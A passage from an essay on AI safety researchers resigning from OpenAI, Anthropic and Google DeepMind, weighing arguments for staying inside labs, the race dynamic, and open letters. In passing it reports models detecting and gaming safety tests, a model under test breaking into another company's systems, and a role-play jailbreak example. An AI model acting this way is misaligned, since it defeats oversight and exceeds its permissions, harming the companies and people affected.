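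Access to decisions was the one condition that hadn't visibly failed for Brundage, who advised the executives and the board directly. He wrote that he had already told them a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and had done much of what he set out to do. This may mean that they weren't listening, since there would surely be more to advise on as the models improved. But an adviser can also run out of new things to say well before a company has acted on the old ones, and it is normal to want a change after six years.

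"In short, neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," Brundage wrote, and he thought the world wasn't ready either. Kokotajlo had written almost the same in his farewell email, but Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI. Brundage thought it was still an open question whether OpenAI was on track to be ready, and that the answer depended on regulation, safety culture and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute that they weren't ready yet.

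### How much to read into a polite exit

There are reasons to be careful about the essay's friendly tone. Brundage published it during his last week at OpenAI, and he thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, among others, for comments on earlier drafts. OpenAI had also offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and had assured him that accepting wouldn't mean letting it review his work before publication. Brundage appreciated the offer but hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

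Someone who believes that safety researchers can influence a company from inside also has a reason to leave politely. Public criticism puts pressure on a company and may help to get laws passed, but it also discourages careful people from working there. That could do real damage if staff can still change the company's decisions, though it matters little if the company is beyond persuading. Brundage plainly thought that OpenAI's staff still mattered, so he would have had a motive to keep some complaints to himself. This makes his essay hard to interpret, because he might have written much the same thing whether he was mildly or seriously unhappy.

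His advice to others is better evidence of what he believed. He said that most people who could work at OpenAI should probably do so, and called it "one of the most impactful things that most people could hope to do". He especially recommended jobs in safety and security, but also recommended building the models and products to people who would use their influence to push the company in a safer direction. He argued that much of what AI companies do isn't governed by law, so it depends on the people who work there.

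Brundage made a partial exception for his own field, policy research. He thought some kinds of it were better done outside OpenAI, though the company still needed some people inside pushing for good policies. The distinction is sensible because safety engineers need access to the models and the company is the main user of their work, while policy researchers often write for governments, which may trust the same paper less when it comes from OpenAI. His leaving was therefore consistent with telling the engineers to stay.

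Brundage's advice about building the models is harder to defend. An engineer who makes a model more capable certainly speeds up the company, but she may have no influence over its culture. He doesn't say how much influence would make up for the extra speed, so nearly anyone at OpenAI with a conscience could use his advice as a reason to stay.

### The AGI Readiness team and Campbell

Brundage announced in the same essay that OpenAI was breaking up his team. The economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, would move under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and everyone else would move to other teams. Brundage was handing some projects to a Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. OpenAI later disbanded the Mission Alignment team too.

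Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. She later moved to policy research with Brundage and, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, led a team called Policy Frontiers. She worked on tests for dangerous abilities, how to govern AI agents that act on their own, and whether AI systems might ever be sentient.

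Campbell announced her resignation in a Slack message to colleagues, which she then published. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* quotes the message, in which she wrote that the mission of ensuring safe and beneficial AGI had always driven her. After Brundage left and the team ended, she believed she could "pursue this more effectively externally". She was glad OpenAI had supported "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" she did, and it broke her heart a little that she couldn't see a place to continue it there.

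For Campbell, working from inside seemed to lose its value when she lost her team and, with it, a colleague she relied on. She doesn't complain about limits on publishing, but she wrote that she was unsettled by some of the changes over the previous year or so and by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". That period began around the time of the board crisis, which fits her 2026 testimony that the new directors had worried her. In 2024 she also reminded her colleagues that the mission was "not simply to 'build AGI'", and on the witness stand she again distinguished the mission from the company's products. Her account seems to have changed very little in the intervening eighteen months, even though she was by then a witness for the other side.

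Brundage's departure helped to remove Campbell's reason to stay, but OpenAI could have appointed a new leader instead of dissolving the team. Futurism reported that his resignation led OpenAI to dissolve it. Brundage didn't say who made that decision or whether it came before his decision to leave. If it did, he had lost his team too, though he didn't list this among his reasons for leaving.

One departure can lead to others in this way even when nobody else has changed their mind about the company. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cath and Dan make up a safety team. Ben will stay only if all three of the others do, Cath needs at least two colleagues, and Dan needs one. Ann takes a job at a university. Ben now has too few colleagues, so he leaves. That leaves Cath with only Dan, so she leaves too, and Dan follows because he has no colleagues left. A journalist might reasonably report an exodus of four people,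 but only Ann's circumstances changed at first.

Colleagues' departures can also strengthen the case for staying. When fewer people are left to object to a bad decision, each remaining person's objections may matter more. Whether departures make staying more or less useful depends on the work. One determined person can raise an awkward question at a meeting, but it is much harder to keep up a research programme on AI sentience in a company that has no team for it. This may be why Campbell didn't take the loss of so many colleagues as a reason to stay.

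In his farewell message to staff, Brundage wrote that colleagues had told him they were sad he was leaving because he had often been willing to raise concerns. He answered that people "almost always" think speaking up will hurt them more than it does, and that they had an obligation to do it even when it was hard. His experience may not have been typical. He was a senior manager whose job was to advise the board, and only four months earlier the OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter had done so anonymously. But if he was right, his leaving did less harm than his colleagues feared, because any of them could raise concerns in his place.

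Campbell also had reasons for leaving that weren't criticisms of anyone. She planned to take a break, then read, write and talk to people before choosing her next job. She listed questions she wanted to explore, including how much testing can do to keep AI safe, how stories might help the public understand the risks, and how people could cooperate with AI systems that have something like goals. Some of these questions would be unusual work for any company, however seriously it took safety.

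### Adler and the limits of one lab

*Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler had spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. In the thread announcing his exit, he called his time there "a wild ride with lots of chapters" and said he would miss many parts of it. But he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would even make it that far.

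Brundage thanked Adler, among others, for comments on a draft of his essay, and Adler himself left a few weeks later. In the remarks Nolan quotes, Adler talks about the race to build AGI, which he calls a "very risky gamble". He says that no lab has solved alignment, and that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to solve it in time. In those remarks he doesn't mention Brundage's departure or say which condition for staying had failed.

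Adler described the labs as stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". He argued that even if one lab truly wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing course alone. A example with invented numbers shows how two labs can get stuck in a bad one. If both are careful, each gets a result worth 3. If both hurry, each gets only 1, because the risk of disaster is higher. If one hurries while the other is careful, the hasty lab gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each lab does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 1 when they could have had 3.

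If Adler was right, this limits what anyone can achieve inside a lab, even with access to the chief executive, a good team and complete freedom to publish. A researcher who persuades her company to slow down may only hand the lead to a company that won't. Labs use the same premise in the race argument to justify building AI, but Adler used it to call for regulation. He hoped the labs would be candid about the rules needed to stop the race.

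Safety work inside a lab can still be useful even if the argument is right. Better tests can reduce the danger at any given speed, and some take a company very little time. A lab is also more likely to be candid about regulation if people inside are pressing for it. The labs were racing well before November 2024, so the race alone doesn't explain why Adler left then. He may have thought it was getting worse, come to care about it more, or simply been ready to leave after four years.

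Adler posted the thread announcing his departure on 27 January 2025, the day that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek unsettled American investors. DeepSeek had released a model that BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* described as being as powerful as OpenAI's o1, despite using older chips. Adler had resigned two months earlier, so this can't have been why he left, but the episode was an example of what he was describing. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. A company can do that without cutting corners on safety if the products are nearly finished.

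Adler criticised the race in January, and by April he was also opposing OpenAI itself, as one of the twelve former employees who filed the court brief. The restructuring they objected to probably wasn't his main reason for leaving, because OpenAI didn't announce the plan until December 2024, after he had left.

### Brundage's criticism from outside

Within five months of leaving, Brundage was criticizing OpenAI much more sharply. In March 2025 OpenAI published a document on its approach to safety that discussed GPT-2, a 2019 language model it had at first released only in part for fear of misuse. OpenAI now called that decision an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. OpenAI argued that such caution would make sense if AGI were going to arrive in a sudden leap. It had since come to expect continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by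 learning from the current one.

Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He had been involved in GPT-2's release, and he said the caution over the model had been justified. He also called the way OpenAI released it "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, the company's policy of releasing systems and learning from how people use them. He worried that OpenAI seemed to be shifting the burden of proof, so that it would release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

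The inside-influence argument depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Leike's worried experts have inconclusive test results. If the company has to show that a model is safe, those results are a reason to wait. But if the experts have to show that it is dangerous, the company can go ahead, and their access to the people in charge will help them little.

OpenAI still defends learning from how its models behave in use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks, which then failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then let some people use the model again. It said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, though it came after the model had misbehaved. David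 Robinson rejected the whole approach when he resigned that autumn, saying that the time for trial and error was over, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Some people who follow these departures think Brundage's later criticism shows that his leaving was connected with safety. Others take his original reasons at face value and object to treating everyone who finds better work elsewhere as a protester. Brundage can't have resigned over a document that OpenAI hadn't yet written, but he may well have met the attitude behind it while he worked there. The criticism does support the reason he gave at the time, that he wanted to be free to publish, because it is hard to imagine OpenAI approving it.

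It doesn't amount to regret, either. In March 2025 he was defending work he had done at OpenAI. In the 2024 essay, the closest he comes to regret about his career there is saying he is sad to lose some of his opportunities for influence.

In August 2026, after the employees' petition that had encouraged Kokotajlo, Brundage wrote in the *Guardian* about how AI companies could prepare for a slowdown. According to AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI*, he argued that a company that invests in safety and takes longer over its models doesn't automatically lose the race. If he is right, companies are less stuck in Adler's equilibrium than they seemed, and safety staff who can persuade their own company to delay are more useful there. The employees who signed the petition had all stayed in their jobs, but they took their request to the government.

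## Leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, and colleagues who agreed but stayed

Most of the safety staff who resigned publicly before 2026 left OpenAI, and several of them, including Leike, moved to Anthropic. Nolan observed that Anthropic had largely escaped rebukes from departing staff. But on 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who ran one of Anthropic's safety teams, resigned and posted on X the letter he had written to his colleagues.

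### Sharma's letter

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, and had led the Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it early in 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that Sharma mentions studying why chatbots flatter their users, developing defences against people who want AI's help with bioterrorism, and writing one of the first AI safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm. Someone in Sharma's job would know a good deal about how Anthropic weighs safety against its other goals.

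He says very little about it. He comes closest to complaining when he says that throughout his time there he kept seeing how difficult it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". TinyFish also quotes him mentioning pressures to "set aside what matters most". The American Bazaar took the first remark as a hint that Anthropic doesn't fully live up to the values it professes. That reading may be right, but "our" could refer to the company, his own team or people in general, and an organisation that resisted such pressures would also find it hard to act on its values.

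Sharma wrote that it was clear to him "the time has come to move on", but he didn't say what had made it clear, and he doesn't seem to have named a decision, a release or a broken promise. He puts AI and bioweapons among "a whole series of interconnected crises", so the danger he describes isn't mainly Anthropic's doing. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) quotes his warning that people's wisdom must grow as fast as their power to affect the world.

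Sharma's plans fit that broader worry. Elliott reported that he was going to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". Elliott also noted that Sharma left a week after Anthropic, by then valued at $350 billion, released a powerful new model. Sharma doesn't appear to have given the valuation or the release as a reason for leaving.

He may have seen this difficulty throughout his time at Anthropic, up to two and a half years, but he doesn't explain why he stayed. He might have thought his work on defences against bioweapons was worth the discomfort, which would be a respectable reason. He comes closer to describing cognitive dissonance than most people who have left a lab, but he doesn't say how he dealt with it while he was there.

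### The race argument, as Coxon tells it

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Stanciuc reported that Coxon was leaving the industry.

In a single sentence, Coxon attributes the race argument to Anthropic's staff, who he says are "locked in a race to get there first". Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

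1. AI far beyond human ability is coming soon, and it could kill everyone.
2. If Anthropic stopped, other companies would build it anyway.
3. Whoever builds it first will have a lot of influence over how safe it is.
4. Anthropic would be more careful than the company that would otherwise win.
5. Anthropic's care removes more danger than its participation adds by making the others hurry.
6. So Anthropic should try to get there first, despite the risk.

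Coxon doesn't mention the third and fifth steps, but the argument depends on them. As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic wins and 30% if a rival does. If Anthropic competes and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 25%. If it drops out, the risk is 30%, so competing looks right. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds six percentage points whoever wins, the risk with Anthropic in the race is 31%, and it should stay out.

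Coxon's main objection is that there are options besides racing and dropping out. He thinks anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment", solving the problem in a hurry just before the AI arrives, should first have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". One better trajectory would be an agreement that everybody slows down. If that cut the risk to 10% in the example, a company that gave up the race to seek the agreement would lower the expected risk as long as its chance of success was above one in four.

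Anthropic can answer that a company can race and ask for an agreement to slow down at the same time. That is a good answer unless racing makes an agreement harder to get, which it might, because a rival trying to catch up has less reason to trust such a proposal from the company in front.

He also objects to who is deciding. He wrote that entering the last stage of the race is a "hubristic gamble" and that no one should launch it "from a private company's Slack", the staff messaging service. Saunders had made much the same complaint about OpenAI in 2024. His own objection would hold even if every step of the argument were true, because being the most careful company doesn't give Anthropic the right to take a risk on everyone's behalf.

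In an interview the next day, he also cast some doubt on the second and fourth steps. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead. He didn't say the fears were baseless. But the fourth step flatters Anthropic's staff, and people at any other lab could just as easily believe it about themselves.

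Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. That is fair as far as the general public is concerned, but Coxon did say what he wanted from the industry. He thought that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI model under test broke into another AI company's systems, had made agreements between American labs more viable. He thought preventing a global race might take something more drastic, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He asked researchers at the labs to call for different conditions and not stay quiet because "it's happening anyway".

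### Four months at Anthropic

Nearly all of Coxon's three years had been at OpenAI, and he told Mills that he had spent just four months at Anthropic. That figure is disputed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. A list of signatories shows him as an Anthropic employee by 28 July, which is compatible with any of these accounts.

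He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, even though he had just written that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent if he thinks the race itself is irresponsible, because a company can race without breaking its own rules. His complaint about corner-cutting was a prediction: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Kokotajlo had also resigned over what he expected a company to do, but he had watched OpenAI for about two years first.

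Mills attributes Coxon's breaking point to the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. Models now detect when they are being tested, which Coxon called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This undermines the tests, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Coxon has also said he felt he was contributing to a "potential death race".

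Coxon's job makes that feeling easy to understand. Hubinger can say that his work at Anthropic is meant to make the models safer, but a pretraining researcher makes them more capable. That work can be justified as a contribution to safety only by the race argument, or something close to it, and Coxon no longer accepted that argument.

Leaving cost him money. He said Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he was two months short. Nobody seems to have published a figure for what he gave up, but according to Nolan, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. His refusal to wait two more months for what was probably a large sum is fairly good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which could in theory profit from a rival's embarrassment, but he criticised OpenAI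 more harshly in the same post because he thought many people there hadn't taken in the stakes.

He doesn't seem to have explained why he moved to Anthropic. The race argument would give one reason, because a researcher who moves from a less careful lab to a more careful one weakens the first and strengthens the second. His low opinion of OpenAI's understanding of the danger suggests he may have thought this way, but he may equally have moved for the pay or the colleagues.

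Anthropic has made its case publicly for years, so if Coxon did accept the argument in the spring, he can't have rejected it in September because it was new to him. Working there, he could learn how his colleagues talked about rivals and how the newest models behaved. The Hugging Face attack followed in July, and that month more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down. If those events persuaded him that an agreement was possible, they removed a reason for racing, and he was responding to evidence less than two months old. But he may already have had doubts when he took the job. Apart from his signature on the July letter, there seems to be no public record of what he thought while he worked at Anthropic.

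### Hubinger, Marks and Amodei

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others hadn't. Paddo's answer is that colleagues who had stayed agreed with it. That probably explains much of it, though Coxon's blunt first sentence and a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive 18 minutes before the thread probably helped too.

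In his reply to Coxon, which Stanciuc quotes, Hubinger gave his 10% estimate and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, but he also wrote, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". That is the closest he came to giving a reason for staying, and it is a weak one, because a company can try its best at something it shouldn't attempt.

Posting in a personal capacity, Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors, which is the race argument. If Anthropic would keep building for the money anyway, the race argument may comfort its employees without much affecting what the company does. Like Hubinger, Marks explained the companies' behaviour but not his own decision to stay.

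Coxon and Hubinger have different jobs, so different arguments are available to them, though Stanciuc treats them as having reached opposite verdicts on the same reasoning. Hubinger could think that Anthropic should not be building these models at all and still believe that, while it does, someone should try to make them safe. He needs only the inside-influence argument for that. A 10% chance of extinction can therefore be a reason for a pretraining researcher to leave and for an alignment researcher to stay.

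There is a good case for staying in a job like Hubinger's. The most capable models are inside a few companies, so much of the research has to happen there. If he resigned, Anthropic would presumably replace him, perhaps with someone less worried or less willing to say so. His job also gave his remarks weight. The public can suppose that the companies know better than an outside alignment researcher who says nobody has a plan, but that is harder to suppose when the person saying it is employed to produce the plan. Coxon's warning spread further because Hubinger and Marks hadn't left before he did.

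Anthropic's employees can also point to a time when the company put its business at serious risk for a principle. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop contract terms ruling out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which could have driven away other customers. Anthropic refused, and went to court after the Pentagon made the designation. Turner, who had quit Google over the same kind of contract, concludes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that at Anthropic "ethics won". This supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, though refusing a customer is different from slowing down while a competitor pulls ahead.

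Like any argument for influencing a company from inside, this case for staying is hard to test. If Hubinger's estimate rose from 10% to 30%, his work would seem even more urgent. He doesn't appear to have said publicly what would make him leave. Employees also have a financial reason not to ask what would make them leave, since Anthropic's shares are about to go on sale. In the comments on Joe Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader expected that employees who wanted to do good with their shares had mostly arranged to give the money away later, when it might have grown. Another replied that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends first.

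Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, Amodei shared Coxon's worry about AI improving itself. According to paddo, the agreement ended there, and the two differ over "who gets to hold the wheel". Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

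That is a little unfair to Amodei, who had signed the July letter asking the American government to help and wasn't claiming that Anthropic alone should decide. He and Coxon differ more clearly over what a company should do before there is an agreement. Amodei would keep training models, and Coxon thinks this is the gamble. A worried employee must find it reassuring when the chief executive agrees. Kokotajlo had that experience in 2023. By his account, Altman seemed to accept that OpenAI should pivot to safety, but not much changed afterwards.

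### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, gave people at the labs a way to object without resigning. Its signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

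A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures from that first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By early August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). According to an estimate quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The estimate is rough because it takes the size of each workforce from LinkedIn, and it includes people in sales and recruiting.

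The letter starts from the second step of the race argument. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the bad equilibrium Adler described when he left OpenAI. If governments could verify what every lab was doing and enforce an agreement, a lab could slow down without handing the lead to someone worse. An employee who signs can consistently say that the race is dangerous, that her company can't end it alone, and that she will keep working there while she asks governments to end it.

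Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives also signed. An employee who objects by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed takes little risk, and she isn't exactly protesting against her employer. Still, 867 people signed by name on the first day, whereas only one current employee of any lab had put his name to the "right to warn" letter of June 2024. Not everyone felt safe, since another 267 people signed anonymously.

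The signatories also asked only for preparation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises this in his newsletter, Thezvi, as a way to win over people who don't yet want a slowdown. The comments that 70 signatories left show that people with very different levels of worry signed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell thought that building things smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

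Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was much too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" was meant to let the public think of today's misbehaving models while signatories thought of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right, but this also makes the letter an example of Coxon's complaint that insiders choose sensible-sounding words for a fear they express more plainly in private.

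Some signatories stated their concerns plainly in their comments. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months, and that at some point they will need more time. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, where Coxon did the same kind of work. He said that models were doing more of that work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. The letter hadn't asked signatories to explain why they stayed, and none of them did.

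Some of the researchers who signed also left. Coxon left six weeks after signing. David Robinson signed while working on safety at OpenAI and announced his resignation in October. Leike, Hubinger and Marks signed and stayed at Anthropic.

The list also places a William Saunders at Anthropic. If he is the man who left OpenAI in 2024, he has joined another lab after saying then that he wanted to avoid "just joining another lab and hoping for the best". He may have had a stronger reason than hope for joining, but he doesn't seem to have given one publicly. The employers on the list aren't wholly reliable, since it places Joshua Achiam at OpenAI weeks after a report that he had left.

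### Google DeepMind

Mills said that other researchers, "particularly from Google", had resigned over safety after years of work. She linked to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), which is about Noam Shazeer, who left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who left for Anthropic. The article doesn't give safety as either man's reason. Axios wrote that top researchers in general weigh money, computing power and whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly.

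Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned on ethical grounds after Google signed a contract in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, as OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) records. In his newsletter, where he writes as turntrout, he said that DeepMind "broke its founding promise" by selling AI to the military without restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions several Google employees who publicly said they had resigned over the deal. Turner knew of only one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said that "management has lost its moral compass". Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to talk freely about AI's dangers. There is little else on record about DeepMind researchers resigning over safety.

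Turner worried mainly about how people would use the models, but he also connected the contract with the danger that worries Hubinger. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google can't see inside a classified military network, and Turner expected that nobody there would be trained to do this.

Turner says he stayed for months because he "wanted change from the inside". In February he posted in an internal channel, urging Google to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. About 250 signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner spent his holidays writing 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, had experts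 in military law look at them, and sent them to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated the proposals.

Turner tested the argument for influencing a company from inside more thoroughly than most people have. He had some effect, and the *New York Times* reported that the court brief had added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. But Google signed the contract anyway, and the contract's ethical terms weren't binding. He answers colleagues who say they should stay and steer with "What steering?" He doubts their influence will ever win a binding provision if it couldn't win one in a case this clear. In a shorter article for Transformer, he adds that when people make a pledge and then stay after their company crosses the line, they teach everyone to take their next pledge less seriously.

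His experience is good evidence of how much influence employees had over a contract that Google's top executives badly wanted. It is weaker evidence about whether safety researchers at DeepMind can improve how the company trains or tests its models, which is the work most of them stay to do. Turner also found that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so objections inside the company sometimes succeed.

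On 1 January he recorded a forecast of whether he would leave DeepMind that year, so he had thought of leaving before the campaign began. In February, when he realised that Google would probably sign the contract, he began to think he might do better safety work elsewhere. When he tried to work after the signing, he writes, "My brain said 'no'". He believes he would have stayed a few more months without the contract, so it may have affected only when he left. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

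Turner also suggests why Hassabis stayed. Hassabis had once tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, and Google's chief executive refused. Only afterwards, Turner says, did Hassabis conclude that such boards wouldn't do the right thing under pressure and that trust and a seat at the table worked better. Turner thinks someone in that seat faces the same pressure with worse incentives, including shares, friendships and "a self-image tied to the company". On this account, Hassabis's change of mind would be self-justification, a decision that what he couldn't get was never worth having. But he may also have learned from the events at OpenAI in November 2023, which showed that a board with formal power over a lab can lose.

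Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner welcomed his departure as keeping the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public connects it to the Pentagon deal. According to Turner, Andreas Kirsch reached the same conclusion about trust in his own essay, but Kirsch was still a research scientist at DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had signed the "right to warn" letter by name in 2024, was also still a research scientist there. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and wrote that companies have incentives to go as fast as they can "even if there are risks".

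## David Robinson and Zoë Hitzig: leaving OpenAI in 2026

David Robinson was one of the OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He resigned about two months later and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. In three and a half years at the company, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches.

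Josh Marshall describes Robinson's job in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a Talking Points Memo piece he wrote after watching Robinson's interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. Robinson, who isn't a programmer or a data scientist, had a team that worked between the people building the models and the interested public, explaining what a model does, how it works and how it might be dangerous. Someone in that position probably learns more about the whole company than most engineers do, though he depends on what they tell him.

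### A sceptic who became worried

When Robinson joined in 2023, he doubted both the industry's grand promises and the predictions of doom, according to Marshall. Three years later, he was no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong.

Robinson's early scepticism helps explain why he stayed. Saunders and Kokotajlo joined OpenAI already worried about where AI was heading, so each sign of carelessness gave them another reason to leave. Robinson stayed through the board crisis and the end of both the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. To someone who expected ordinary risks from AI, those events may have looked like common bad management, and explaining the models honestly to the public would still have been worthwhile.

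Robinson became more worried while OpenAI was paying him, when becoming less worried would have been more comfortable. His colleagues may still have influenced him, since fear of catastrophe is common at frontier labs. Marshall suspected that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and thought he heard some of them when Robinson and Klein discussed "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". But Robinson had also spent years overseeing reports on what the tests found, which is a better reason to change one's mind.

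Robinson wants governments to regulate advanced AI roughly as they regulate nuclear power or aviation. Being unable to rule out a catastrophe is enough to support that policy, even without expecting one. In both industries, a company has to show that its design is safe before it can operate, and a regulator who can't tell whether a reactor will melt down doesn't license it.

It is harder to say when Robinson began to doubt OpenAI itself. By signing the July letter, he showed that he wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, but Altman supported the letter too. Robinson was reportedly still recruiting for his team on 10 September, though this seems to be unconfirmed. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of other media reports, puts his resignation in about the last week of that month. If both dates are right, he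 went from recruiting to resigning in two or three weeks. He may have decided quickly, or he may have kept doing his job as a manager while he decided. He could also have thought that the team needed good people whether or not he led it, although recruits would presumably have wanted to know that he was considering leaving.

### Learning from failures

OpenAI calls its approach to releasing models iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches what goes wrong, fixes it, and uses what it learned to make the next model safer. Someone among millions of users will find problems that a few dozen testers might never have thought of. For example, users might discover that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison if they say it is for a play. OpenAI would then block the trick, add it to the tests for later models, and perhaps build a monitor that looks for similar requests.

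There is a good case for working this way. No theory can predict everything a large model will do, so somebody has to try it. Frequent releases also keep each step fairly small and give the public time to adapt. If a company kept its models secret for years and then released one, the model might surprise both the public and the company.

Iterative deployment can also give safety staff a reason to stay. If the company learns through its failures, a bad launch isn't a reason to resign, and the people who understand the last failure are best placed to prevent the next. Press accounts of Robinson's essay cover his reasons for leaving much more than his reasons for staying. But someone who believed in the method could have worked on twelve safety reports and felt each time that he was helping to make the next model safer.

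As with the inside-influence argument, a researcher can keep relying on this reason after almost any bad news, because each failure leads to a repair. The researcher therefore needs a way to tell whether the failures are becoming too serious to learn from.

As an invented example, suppose every release has one fault that the tests missed. The fault does $1 million of damage before OpenAI repairs it, and the repair prevents $20 million of damage later, so OpenAI should keep releasing models. Now suppose the models become good at cyberattacks, and one fault in 50 does $10 billion of damage before anyone can stop it. The average damage per release rises to about $200 million, ten times what the repair prevents. Even if OpenAI repaired faults as quickly and skilfully as before, releasing models would now do more damage than it prevented.

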